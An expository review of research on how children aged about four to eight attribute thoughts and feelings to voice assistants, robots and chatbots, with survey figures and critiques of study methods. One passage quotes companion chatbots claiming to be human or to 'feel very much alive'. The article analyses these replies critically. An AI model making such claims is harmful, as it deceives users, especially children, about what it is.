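# Young Children and Conversational AI: Attribution of Mind, Sense of Self and Safeguards in Early Schooling

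## What it means for a young child to confuse a machine with a person

Conversational AI means machines that a person can talk with: voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, chatbots such as ChatGPT, social robots, and internet-connected toys that speak. Older assistants relied largely on scripted replies, while many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a system trained on existing text to generate new text. Children encounter these machines in early schooling, which covers preschool and the first primary grades, from roughly age four to eight. At that age they are still learning which things have minds and forming a sense of self, partly from how others respond to them. Psychologists, teachers and lawmakers worry that young children may confuse the machine with a person. Such confusion can refer to several different states of mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for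 another.

Lovato, Piper and Wartella (2019), in *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, recorded what children asked Google Assistant. The five- and six-year-olds often wanted facts about science, math or the weather, but they also asked questions such as "How old are you?" and "What's your favorite color?" If a five-year-old girl asked the assistant its favorite color, heard that it liked blue, and replied that blue was her favorite too, an adult overhearing them could not tell from the exchange what she believed about the assistant.

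### Four meanings of confusion

A young child may think that a woman is speaking to her from somewhere, as on a telephone. This is a mistake of identity, and to detect it a researcher has to ask the child what the speaker is. Xu and Warschauer (2020), in *What Are You Talking To?*, asked children aged three to six who had just used a Google Assistant. Seventeen percent called it a human or a girl, while the majority called it a device, a machine or a phone. The children who took it for a living being were all three years old, and every six-year-old classed it as an artifact. The word "girl" proves little, since children also call a doll a girl. The wording of the question also matters. Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, asked children aged seven to twelve, and adults, how much Alexa was like a real person. Between 30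 and 40 percent of each group said that it was, with no significant difference between them. Presumably few of the adults thought Alexa was a person, so a "yes" to that question measures resemblance and is almost no evidence of mistaken identity.

A child may also know that she is talking to a machine and still think that it likes blue. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to something that is not human. In Xu and Warschauer's study, most children said that the assistant could think and remember things, and fewer said that it had emotions or could feel things as a friend does. *Using Without Understanding*, Rosada and Krämer's study of German primary school children, also found that children attributed some human qualities to a chatbot but not others (reported in Children of the Digital Age, *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?*, 2026). Researchers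 therefore have to ask separately whether the machine can think, remember or be sad, because a single question about whether it is "real" would miss these distinctions.

Researchers also need something to compare children's answers with, and the choice of comparison can change the result. Children of the Digital Age, an online-safety group, describes an experiment in which Ying Xu and colleagues (2025) had 119 children aged four to eight tell stories with one of three partners: a chatbot, an adult in the room, or an adult whose voice came through a speaker. The children credited the chatbot with some ability to think and act, but with less ability to feel than the adult they could see. The contrast was less clear when the adult was only a voice, so some of what children seem to believe about machines may apply to any voice without a visible body.

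The third possibility is that she is playing. Children hold long conversations with stuffed animals without expecting the animals to have opinions. To tell whether children are playing, researchers have to watch what they do over time and whether they readily step out of the game. Kanda and colleagues (2007) left a robot in an elementary school for two months and found that pupils often asked it personal questions at first but did so less over time. Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) saw the same change in children aged eight to ten, who moved from asking a chatbot questions like "Do you go to school?" toward asking it for help or information. If the children had believed they were making a friend, one would expect them to ask more personal questions over time. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a child might also stop asking because the answers were dull. Adults behave socially toward machines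 too. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, found that people praised a computer more warmly when the computer itself asked them to assess it. So a child's "please" or "your turn" does not by itself show that the child believes anybody is there to hear it.

Finally, a child may rely on the machine as she would on a person. Relying on a machine doesn't require a false belief about what it is, since everyone relies on clocks. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, which is why they can betray us and a clock cannot. By that standard, a child trusts a chatbot as a person when she expects it to want what is good for her. Most of the children in Rosada and Krämer's study believed that the chatbot really wanted to help them, and many trusted it to answer truthfully, though they were less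 sure that it could keep a secret. Children's stated opinions are only part of the evidence. It matters more whom they ask when a person and a machine are both available, and whether they keep accepting the machine's answers after it has made a mistake.

Surveys often fail to distinguish these meanings. For *Gen Alpha 2026 Media and Entertainment Trends* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,018 American parents in May 2026 about their youngest child aged twelve or under. Sixty-three percent said that the description "treats AI as if it has feelings or personality" fitted their child. A parent could truthfully say this of a child who believes that Alexa gets lonely, pretends that it does, or merely says good night to it. In the same poll, 78 percent said that their child understood that AI tools can be wrong, and 68 percent said that their child trusted information from AI without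 questioning it. Many parents must have said both. Both can be true because reliance differs from belief. A child can know that AI tools make mistakes and still accept a particular answer without questioning it.

### How children sort the living from the made

The idea that young children attribute minds to inanimate things goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929), he reported long interviews in which he and his collaborators asked children questions such as whether the sun knows that it is moving, or whether a stone would feel a pinprick. He called the tendency to answer yes animism, and he arranged the answers in four stages. Up to the age of about six or seven, children may attribute awareness to anything that is active. Next they restrict it to things that move, such as a bicycle. From about eight or nine they require that the thing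 move by itself, and at eleven or twelve they restrict awareness to animals. Piaget thought that the youngest children had not yet separated their own inner life from the outside world, and so assumed that things like the wind had purposes as they themselves did.

A smart speaker fits this scheme badly. It never moves, so a child who judged by movement alone should class it with the table. But it can hold a conversation, which no object that Piaget's children met could do. When Xu and Warschauer asked children why they thought the assistant could think, the children often pointed to its conversation, especially the way its answers followed from what they had said.

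Later psychologists also doubted that young children judge mainly by what they can see. In *Insides and Essences*, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (1991) asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, and then a dog without its fur. The children more often said that the dog without its insides was no longer a dog and could no longer bark. In *The Essential Child* (2003), Gelman argued more generally that children expect members of a natural kind to share a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are, even when the children don't know what that nature is. Piaget had also asked many of his questions about things that a small child cannot inspect, such as the sun and the clouds.

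On this account, thinking about a talking machine's insides is a good way for a child to find out what it is, but those insides are sealed in plastic. Xu and Warschauer asked their participants to draw what was inside a Google Home speaker. Some drew tangled wires, and one explained that a red line joined the others and made them work together. One child spoke of a person living inside, and another said "He needs food." A third drew a figure in a dress and explained that Google was a girl "but she doesn't have arms." All of them were reasoning about hidden causes, as Gelman would predict, but they lacked information. Somewhat older children have more of it. Festerling and Siraj (2020), in *Alexa, What Are You?*, found that many six- to ten-year-olds described Alexa in terms of computer chips and hard disks. Some argued that people must put their own intelligence into whatever they build,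 so nothing they build can be cleverer than they are.

Children also develop theory of mind over the same years, which is the understanding that others have beliefs and wishes that can differ from one's own. The classic test comes from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983). Children hear that a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out, and that his mother then moves it to another. They are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Most three-year-olds name the cupboard where the chocolate really is. By five, most children say that Maxi will look where he left it, which means that they can attribute a false belief to someone else. Children tend to understand later that a person may feel one thing and show another, and at around six or seven they begin to reason about what one person thinks another person thinks.

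A better theory of mind may help a child see through a machine sooner, but it may also lead her to attribute more to it, since she has to understand false beliefs before she can credit a machine with one. Her understanding of human minds may also not apply to the machine. In *Theory of AI Mind*, Dietz and colleagues (2023) showed children and adults videos in which someone told different things to two people, or to two smart speakers connected to the internet. Adults inferred that the speakers would share what either had heard. Some children assumed that each speaker, like a person, knew only what it had been told. They were applying a correct theory of human minds to devices that store their information elsewhere. Machines that talk about their own feelings are harder for a child to interpret. A six-year-old may have learned that a smiling aunt can be sad, but this teaches her that a smile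 can hide a different feeling, not what to make of an expression that may have no feeling behind it.

Some psychologists think the choice between living thing and object is out of date. Peter Kahn and colleagues have proposed that children who grow up with talking, responsive machines place them in a new category, neither alive nor a mere object. The best-known evidence comes from a humanoid robot called Robovie. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had children aged nine, twelve and fifteen play a game with it until an experimenter cut its turn short and put it in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair. In interviews afterwards, many of the children agreed that the treatment was unjust, but far fewer thought the robot should have civil rights such as voting or being paid. This pattern fits the idea of a new category, because people grant both just treatment and civil rights to other people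 but neither to ordinary objects.

Those children were too old to settle anything about early schooling. A considerable number of the younger children in Xu and Warschauer's study similarly would not class the assistant as either a person or an artifact, and described it as "like a human but not a human" or as "magic." Such an answer has at least two readings. It may express a category of its own, or it may be what a child says when she is unsure which of two familiar categories applies and an adult is waiting for a reply. A child who has a real in-between category should be able to say what an unfamiliar talking machine can and cannot do, give the same answer a month later, and keep the category after learning how the machine works. All the six-year-olds in the study called the assistant an artifact, which is some evidence against such a category, at least for a speaker without a face or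 limbs. For now, it seems safer to treat the in-between category as a description of what some children say than as an established fact about how they think.

### Why a reply can make a machine seem like someone

Adults anthropomorphize too, though to varying degrees and only some of the time. *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out to explain when people do it, treating it as a guess followed by a correction. People know a great deal about being human, starting with their own experience, and this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar that acts. They then adjust the guess if they know better and make the effort to use that knowledge. How much they adjust it also depends on two motives. People want to understand and predict what a thing will do and deal with it competently, and a human model gives them a way to do so when they have no other.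 They also want company, which leads people who are short of human contact to look for it elsewhere.

Later experiments with adults gave some evidence for both wishes. Epley and colleagues (2008) found that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets, and Waytz and colleagues (2010) found that people saw more of a mind in devices that behaved unpredictably. The 2007 paper also argues that children learn about themselves and their families well before they learn how other sorts of agent work, so they should be even quicker than adults to assume that something is like a human, and have less knowledge with which to correct that assumption.

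A chatbot's reply shows how the three factors might combine. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips collected answers that companion chatbots gave in November 2026 to the question "Are you human?" One, playing Oscar Wilde, insisted that it was. Another, on a site called Nastia, answered, "I'm not quite human, but I feel very much alive in here." It added that its technology let it think and respond like a person, though it had no body. These were companion services and no child took part, so what follows applies the theory and is not a finding.

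A five-year-old interprets the reply through her knowledge of humans. She understands "feel" and "alive" from her own life, and "in here" suggests an occupant, much like the person one child imagined inside the Google speaker. Some idea of how a program composes sentences might correct her guess, but the reply gives her none. Her wish to predict the machine also leads her to treat it as a person. She asked because she wanted to know what she was dealing with, and she has learned only that it thinks like a person, so she can best guess what it will do next by asking herself what a person would do. The reply appeals to a wish for company, because it sounds friendly and leaves room for another question. According to the theory, that appeal should be stronger for a child alone in her bedroom than for the same child at a table full of cousins.

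The reply also appears honest about the first of the four confusions, since it denies being human. But it encourages the child to attribute feelings to something the child knows is a machine, and the phrase "not quite human" comes close to stating the in-between category explicitly. First-person phrasing, a voice, a name and a memory of earlier conversations are all features of chatbots that can prompt anthropomorphism. The theory predicts when people will talk and act as if a thing had a mind, but it is much less definite about whether they believe it does. A lonely child might come to think that the chatbot cares about her, or she might eagerly pretend that it does.

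### How many children under nine use conversational AI

Figures for this age group are limited, and nearly all come from parents. The clearest are American. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports a May 2025 survey in which parents said whether, as far as they knew, their child ever used or interacted with certain devices and services.

| Age of child | Voice assistant | AI chatbot |
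|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 27% | no figure |
| 5 to 7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 53% | 15% |

In the spring of 2025, an American child in the early grades who talked with a machine was usually talking to a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri. Voice assistants and chatbots are converging, since Amazon announced a version of Alexa built on large language models that same year.

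Another survey from 2025 found much wider use than Pew's 3 percent for chatbots, most likely because it asked about "AI," a word parents can apply to a reading app that adjusts its level as easily as to a chatbot. The nonprofit Common Sense Media announced in *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) that one in three young children use AI for learning. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) gives the exact share as 29 percent, based on 1,578 parents of children aged eight or under who were asked whether their child had ever used AI for school-related learning. Of the parents whose children had used AI tools, 55 percent thought it had made no difference to the child's understanding of school material, and 23 percent thought the effect was mostly positive. Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025) also gives 39 percent for learning school-related material, which may rest on a smaller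 group of parents.

By May 2026 the numbers look much higher. Morning Consult found that 31 percent of children had used a chatbot for homework or learning in the previous three months, the same share as had used a voice assistant, and 12 percent had used an AI companion or social app. Those percentages cover all children from birth to twelve, with no breakdown by age. Chatbot use has surely grown since Pew's survey, but the poll warrants some caution because some of its other results seem implausible. Among parents with a child of three or younger, 36 percent said they give that child an allowance, and only 27 percent said the child spends no time on social media.

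British research on children's use of AI chatbots by Ofcom, the communications regulator, leaves out most of early schooling. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, draws on a survey of 2,004 children aged eight to seventeen and their parents, carried out in August and September 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The headline could easily be read as covering all children. The Children of the Digital Age article applies the figure of 81 percent, for use in the previous six months, to internet users aged eight to seventeen, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to ages eleven to seventeen. Either way, the survey included nobody under eight. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026),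 published in May, also leaves out children under eight and reports that 56 percent of those aged eight to seventeen used AI.

Other large surveys start with even older children. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 children aged nine and over in 17 European countries, and the nine- and ten-year-olds reported using generative AI for very few activities. In the United States, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of nine-year-olds have tried an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least thirteen. Some children probably start before they turn nine, but the survey does not cover eight-year-olds.

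In Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), nearly half of the parents had bought a talking toy or considered buying one, which measures interest rather than use. The largest gap in the data is classroom use. When a parent reports school-related learning with AI, the child may have been in a first-grade classroom or at home, and none of these figures distinguish between the two.

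## Alexa, Roomba and a humanoid robot: which machines children credit with thoughts and feelings

Voice assistants reached young children years before chatbots did, so most research on whether children attribute minds to machines concerns devices with scripted replies. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, compared three machines. Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, moves by itself, Amazon's Alexa talks, and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall that is common in research laboratories, does both. The 127 children, aged four to eleven, lived in and around a small university town in the northeastern United States, and nine in ten had a main caregiver with a college degree. Most already knew Alexa and Roomba, but few had seen a Nao.

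Each child watched a clip of each machine, up to twenty seconds long, and then answered questions such as whether Alexa has feelings, like happy and sad. A "no" scored 0. A child who said yes then chose between a little bit, a medium amount and a lot, which scored 1, 2 and 3. The researchers asked in the same way about hunger, pain, fear, thinking and knowing good from bad, and whether it was okay to hit the machine or yell at it. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that shows which answers tend to go together, and found three groups: experience (mostly bodily sensations and emotions), mind (mostly thinking, choosing and knowing good from bad) and moral treatment.

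| Machine | Experience (0–3) | Mind (0–3) | Moral treatment (0–3) | Like a computer (0) or a person (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nao | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| Alexa | level with Roomba | 1.06 | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| Roomba | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 0.95 |

(The manuscript repeats Nao's experience score under Alexa, apparently by mistake, since its statistical tests put Alexa below Nao and level with Roomba.)

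Children credited Alexa with about as much mind as the humanoid robot Nao, although Alexa has no face or limbs. Nao's body seems to have mattered for experience, where Nao scored well above Alexa and Roomba. Children who said Roomba had feelings also tended to say it could feel pain or hunger. Those who said Alexa had feelings tended instead to say it could think, as if it could be upset without having a body.

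Kushnir summed up the contrast in the title phrase of Duke University's *Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend*, but the phrase goes beyond what the scores show. An average of 1.06 is close to "a little bit." It could mean that nearly every child gave that answer, or that about a third said "a lot" and the rest said no. The researchers also didn't ask the same questions about a pet or a friend, so Alexa's score can't be compared with scores for either.

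Scores fell with age. With each additional year, the mind score fell by about 0.16 points, moral treatment by 0.14 and experience by between 0.18 and 0.25, with the steepest drop for Nao. Between ages four and eight, the drop in the mind score was roughly two-thirds of a point, which is large given that the average for Alexa is about one. But the answers in the last column of the table did not differ reliably with age. The youngest children, like the oldest, placed Alexa near the computer end of the scale. So the youngest children had a broader idea of what a computer can do, but mostly did not mistake Alexa for a person.

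Older children may credit machines with fewer thoughts and feelings because they have seen them fail more often. One six-year-old said that Alexa couldn't get upset because "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that.'" However, how many kinds of device a child had used did not predict the answers once the researchers took age into account. That measure was crude, since it left out how often the child used them. Another possibility is that children become stricter about everything that isn't human as they get older, since they also attribute less to animals and spirits.

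The scores for moral treatment are weak evidence of whether children think a machine has a mind. Children objected to hitting a Roomba almost as strongly as to hitting a Nao, though they thought the Roomba was much less capable of thoughts and feelings. Two ten-year-olds' objections to yelling counted equally toward the score, although one said it might break the microphone sensors and the other said the robot would feel really sad.

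### Could the machine have done otherwise?

People usually blame someone for an action only if they think the person could have acted differently. A machine that only follows instructions could not have acted differently. Asking a child whether a machine "had to" do something or "could choose" to do otherwise therefore tests whether the child thinks it follows a program or makes its own decisions. A child might well say that Alexa thinks and still believe that it has no choice.

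Flanagan and colleagues told children, for example, that someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and today it was cleaning the bedroom. For each of the three machines, between 54 and 58 percent of the children said it could have chosen to do something else. The odds of that answer fell by about 37 percent with each additional year of age. At that rate, if 80 percent of children of one age gave it, about 72 percent of those a year older would.

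The researchers also described accidents, such as Roomba running over someone's toe while cleaning or Alexa saying something that made a person cry. Seventy-nine percent of children said that Alexa could have chosen not to, but only 24 percent thought that it had upset the person on purpose. Most children seem to have judged Alexa much as they would a careless person, who meant no harm but could have avoided it. Only the ten- and eleven-year-olds did not reliably lean toward seeing the act as a free choice. Children who said that a machine could have avoided the harm also tended to give it higher scores for mind.

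These answers have other possible explanations. In the accident stories, the machine was doing its usual job and nobody had programmed it to hurt anyone, so "it could choose not to" might mean only that a Roomba can go around a toe. Some children may not have understood what programming is. The experimenter defined the word for sixteen children who asked or seemed confused, and thirteen of them then said that the machines could go against their program. "On purpose" is also ambiguous. Older children more often said that a machine did its ordinary job on purpose, probably meaning that somebody had designed it to.

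### Two speakers called Paisia

Flanagan and colleagues asked how much mind a machine has. The experiment in Dietz, Outa and colleagues' *Theory of AI Mind* (2023) asked instead where one machine's mind stops and another's begins. It adapts the false-belief task about Maxi's chocolate. Participants watched videos of a man called Scotty:

1. In a home office, Scotty tells a smart speaker named Paisia that his favorite song is "The Wheels on the Bus." It replies that it will remember this, and plays the song when he asks.
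2. In the dining room, he tells a second speaker, also named Paisia, that his favorite song is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider." It plays that one.
3. He returns to the office and asks the first speaker for his favorite song. The video stops before it responds, and the viewer has to say which song it will play.

Other participants saw the same script with two women, both named Paisia, who played the songs on a phone. The woman in the office has not heard about the spider, so she should play "The Wheels on the Bus." Two smart speakers in one house can share stored information, and if they do, the one in the office should play "The Itsy Bitsy Spider." The 57 adults mostly chose the old song for the woman and the new one for the speaker. Having several smart speakers at home made no detectable difference.

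The 131 children, aged three to eight, did not distinguish between the women and the speakers. By age five, they expected each speaker, like each woman, to know only what Scotty had told it. Their answers about the women closely followed their scores on standard false-belief questions, which suggests that the new task measures what it is supposed to. The oldest children with several speakers at home seemed to be starting to answer more like adults, but the statistical test did not confirm this.

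A three-year-old's correct answer about the speakers doesn't show that she knows how the devices work. Three-year-olds who don't yet understand false beliefs tend to pick the song that is Scotty's favorite now, no matter who or what is playing it, and for the speakers this matches the adults' answer. Five-year-olds answer incorrectly about the speakers because they understand other people better.

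Treating two speakers like two people is a subtler error than thinking a speaker is human. If a child thinks a woman is talking from inside the speaker, she is wrong about what it is, and an adult can tell her so. But a child who expects the office speaker to play the old song may know quite well that it is a machine. She can't tell from its voice or appearance that it shares information with the speaker in the next room, and hearing that it isn't alive would not correct her. The mistake could matter in practice, because a child might tell the speaker in her bedroom something she would never say to the one in the kitchen.

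Still, the procedure may have encouraged the error. The experimenter stressed to the children that there were two Paisias and that Scotty would talk to one and then the other. The speakers differed in size and color, and the final question was about "this Paisia." No one said that the two were connected, though adults apparently assumed they were.

### What Scottish pupils said about their own speakers

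In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) asked children aged six to eleven about a device that most of them used at home. In 2022, 166 pupils at two Scottish primary schools filled in a questionnaire, and 92 percent of them had a smart speaker. The percentages come only from pupils aged eight and over. Six- and seven-year-olds took part only in the group interviews, which involved 28 children.

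| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Only 1 percent of children classed such a device as human, while 82 percent chose "artificial intelligence" and 15 percent "object." Knowing the right name evidently did not settle for them whether it had feelings. The answers also did not change steadily with age. Eight- and eleven-year-olds were equally likely to say it had no feelings (40 percent), and nine- and ten-year-olds were more often unsure.

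In the interviews, some children reasoned that Alexa sings "Happy Birthday" because it is happy, or falls silent after a user shouts because it is sulking. Others were polite in case there was "someone inside" who might be offended. Children also disagreed about whether to trust Alexa with secrets. An eight-year-old who did said, "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not." A ten-year-old worried that a secret would travel from one Alexa to another until a friend's device repeated it. He exaggerated the connection between devices, but he understood that there was one, unlike the children in the Paisia experiment.

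Researchers disagree about how much these misunderstandings matter. Robertson blames designers for making AI seem more human than it is, which she calls very confusing for children. In Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings*, the psychologist Madeline Reinecke, who was not involved in the study, said children's overestimates were probably "relatively harmless in the grand scheme" of their cognitive development. She may be right about a child who thinks Alexa is happy on her birthday, but a child who confides in Alexa because it has no mouth is more concerning.

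### Robovie in the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) examined children's moral concern for a robot, but none of the 90 children tested was younger than nine. The robot, Robovie, shook hands with each child, talked about coral and asked for a hug. The experimenter then put it in a closet, and on the way there Robovie said that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark.

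In the interview that followed, 54 percent of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 percent for a person and none for a broom. Fifty-seven percent of nine-year-olds objected to putting Robovie there, as did 70 percent of twelve-year-olds and 37 percent of fifteen-year-olds. Sixty percent of all the children said Robovie had feelings, and 38 percent gave an in-between answer when asked whether it was a living being. Only a third would have let it vote, and few objected to people owning or selling it.

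A hidden person controlled Robovie because the researchers wanted behavior that no robot of the time could manage alone. When the interviewer mentioned that another child had suspected this, 81 percent of the children disagreed with that child. The intelligence they detected in the conversation was real, but it came from the operator. So the study is weak evidence of how children saw the robots of 2012, and perhaps better evidence of how they might respond to a machine that really can hold such a conversation.

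### Yes/no questions, hints and pretending

Young children tend to say yes to adults' questions, and Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their youngest participants' scores. It could also explain some of the decline in scores with age, if older children say yes less readily. But this tendency can't explain everything, because it should raise the scores of all three machines equally, and Roomba scored lower for mind than Alexa. Belief in free choice also declined with age, even though children answered that question by picking between "had to" and "could choose" rather than answering yes or no.

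The answer options also affect the results. In the Scottish survey, between a third and a half of the pupils chose "maybe" when asked about a smart speaker's feelings, whether it takes offense or whether it thinks. An interviewer who accepts only yes or no records these unsure pupils as believing or denying it. Wording can have as large an effect. A third of the pupils said that a smart speaker makes decisions, but only 13 percent said that it chooses to do things, though few adults could explain the difference.

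Some studies strongly hint at the answer. Robovie told children that its feelings were hurt shortly before the interviewer asked whether it had feelings, so those who said yes may have been relying on what it had told them. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom introduced a character with the words "This is Drew" and described him as a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Another boy then pushed Drew over or called him a mean name. The name, the pronoun "he" and the mistreatment all invite sympathy, and in the first of their experiments even the bear scored 1.25 out of 3 for experiences such as fear and hunger. Flanagan's participants gave Nao, a robot that can walk and talk, only 0.83. The questions were not identical, but the story about Drew may explain part of the gap.

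Children's responses to the bear also raise the suspicion that they were playing along. Reinecke and colleagues tried to test this in a later experiment where being generous meant giving something up. Children aged five to ten could keep four tokens to spend on a prize or give some to a boy, a robot, a bear or a rock. Some gave tokens to the rock. They may have been pretending or wanted to look generous in front of the experimenter, and the researchers concede that they could not rule out pretense. Yet children's ratings of the robot's experience fell more steeply with age than their ratings of the bear's or the rock's. If children were just growing out of a game, we would expect similar declines for all three, although the bear and the rock had less far to fall.

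Kahn and colleagues had already rejected the idea that their participants were pretending, partly because the children kept to their views through a long and sometimes challenging interview. They also cited an experiment by their colleague Rachel Severson, who asked seven- and ten-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel their touch. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the dinosaur. This is probably the best evidence that children aren't just pretending, but it doesn't cover children under seven, who seem the most likely to pretend. Pretence and sincere belief can also coexist. A review of research on newer chatbots, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), groups eight studies in which children knew that they were dealing with a machine and suspended disbelief to play.

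### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All the machines above are from before 2025. Alexa and the two Paisias gave stock replies, Nao recited lines from a film, and a hidden operator controlled Robovie. Flanagan and colleagues conducted some interviews over Zoom in April 2020 because of the pandemic, so most of the other interviews probably took place earlier. If children do learn a machine's limits by watching it fail, a machine that rarely has to say "I'm not sure about that" could seem to have a mind for longer.

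Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, came closest to repeating the older interviews with a generative system. They showed 37 American children aged six to ten a "SmartBot" that wrote a story and made a picture on request. Ninety-five percent said it was not alive, about half said it could think for itself, and 22 percent said it had feelings. As with Alexa in the earlier studies, children credited it with thinking more than with feeling. Answers did not change reliably with age, but with so few children the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

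The study also asked the same questions about a human teacher, Ms. Shelby, a comparison that Flanagan's study lacked. On average, the children attributed almost as much agency, such as making decisions and thinking for oneself, to the SmartBot as to her. This similarity is hard to interpret because the children gave surprisingly low ratings to Ms. Shelby. Across four questions, about whether she was alive, had feelings, could be offended and had friends, they said yes only 54 percent of the time. Hardly any child of six can really doubt that a teacher is alive. Perhaps the children answered cautiously because Ms. Shelby was a character in a story, or perhaps they found the questions strange.

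Researchers can also study what children infer from a machine's behavior. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi and colleagues, 2026) found that preschoolers inferred what a person liked from where the person looked, but did not do this with a robot. A child might therefore say that a robot has feelings and still not interpret its gaze as she would a person's. None of these newer studies had children talk with a language model before asking them what it could feel. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) did this with a storytelling chatbot called Fluffo.

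## Fluffo the storytelling chatbot: what five- and six-year-olds attribute to a language model

Fluffo appears on a screen as a red panda with an animated face. Pilyoung Kim, a developmental psychologist at the University of Denver, and her colleagues built it on GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, and told children it lived in the nearby mountains. They posted their results in December 2025 as a preprint, *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2026) published the journal version, *Young Children's Anthropomorphism of an AI-Powered Conversational Agent*, in June.

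Each child came to the laboratory with a parent. After small talk with Fluffo about things like its favorite food, the child and parent spent five minutes drawing a picture to base a story on. The child then told stories in three sessions of up to ten minutes each: with Fluffo alone, with the parent alone, and with both. The researchers varied whether Fluffo or the parent came first, but the session with both always came last. Software turned the child's speech into text for GPT-4, and a researcher screened every reply before a synthetic voice spoke it. Children who use a chatbot at home rarely have an adult screening its replies.

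The 23 children were five or six years old and all White, and 19 of their parents had at least a bachelor's degree. Nearly all of the children used a smart speaker, but only two had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### What the children said Fluffo could do

After the last session, a researcher asked each child the same yes-or-no questions about Fluffo and about the parent. The questionnaire came from an Italian team that had used it to study robots, as Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*. It has 25 questions, five in each of five domains, and each yes scores one point.

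| Domain | Fluffo (0–5) | Parent (0–5) | Fluffo's score as a share of the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 | 81% |
| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 | 73% |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 | 81% |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 | 92% |

Parents scored reliably higher than Fluffo in all four domains. The gap was smallest for knowing and largest for feeling, which matches what children in earlier studies said about Alexa and the SmartBot. This order is only suggestive, though, because the difference in the gap between domains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

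The questionnaire counts how many abilities a child grants Fluffo, so a child who thinks Fluffo is slightly sad now and then adds the same point as one who thinks it is miserable. The 73 percent therefore doesn't mean that children thought Fluffo felt three-quarters as much as their mothers do. Flanagan's scale did measure degree, so Alexa's scores on it can't be compared with Fluffo's. Children also varied widely around the average for feeling, from granting Fluffo none of the five feelings on the list to granting it all of them.

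Some of the children's "yes" answers were close to correct. Fluffo took in what the children said, so a child who said it could hear was roughly right, though nothing in the setup as described would have let it see. Adults still argue about whether GPT-4 understands a story, so a high score for knowing is weaker evidence of a mistake than a high score for feeling.

Kim and colleagues dropped the fifth domain, wants and intentions, because answers were missing for 12 of the 23 children. This is unfortunate, because children in the Italian study attributed wants and intentions more readily than anything else. This domain also bears most directly on trust, if trusting someone as a person means expecting them to want what is good for you.

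Fluffo's scores were closer to a person's than robots' scores were in a study by Manzi and colleagues, but the language model may not be the reason. Manzi and colleagues showed Italian children aged five, seven and nine a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots, Nao or Robovie. The person averaged 4.6 out of five and the robots 2.7, or 59 percent of the person's score. Fluffo's average over its four domains was 82 percent of the parents' average. However, the Italian children only looked at pictures, while Kim's had just spent up to twenty minutes telling stories with Fluffo. Kim's children were also younger on average, and the five-year-olds in Italy scored robots about half a point higher than the older children did. Either difference could have raised Fluffo's scores.

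Fluffo scored 3.71 for imagination, although the Italian children largely reserved pretending and joking for people. Fluffo had made up stories with Kim's participants, and it seems plausible that they judged it by what they had seen it do. The Italian study also suggests another reading of Fluffo's low score for feeling. Five-year-olds in that study attributed fewer emotions to Nao than older children did, mainly because they denied that it could be angry, sad or afraid. If Kim's participants did the same, they may have seen Fluffo as a cheerful playmate rather than as something without feelings.

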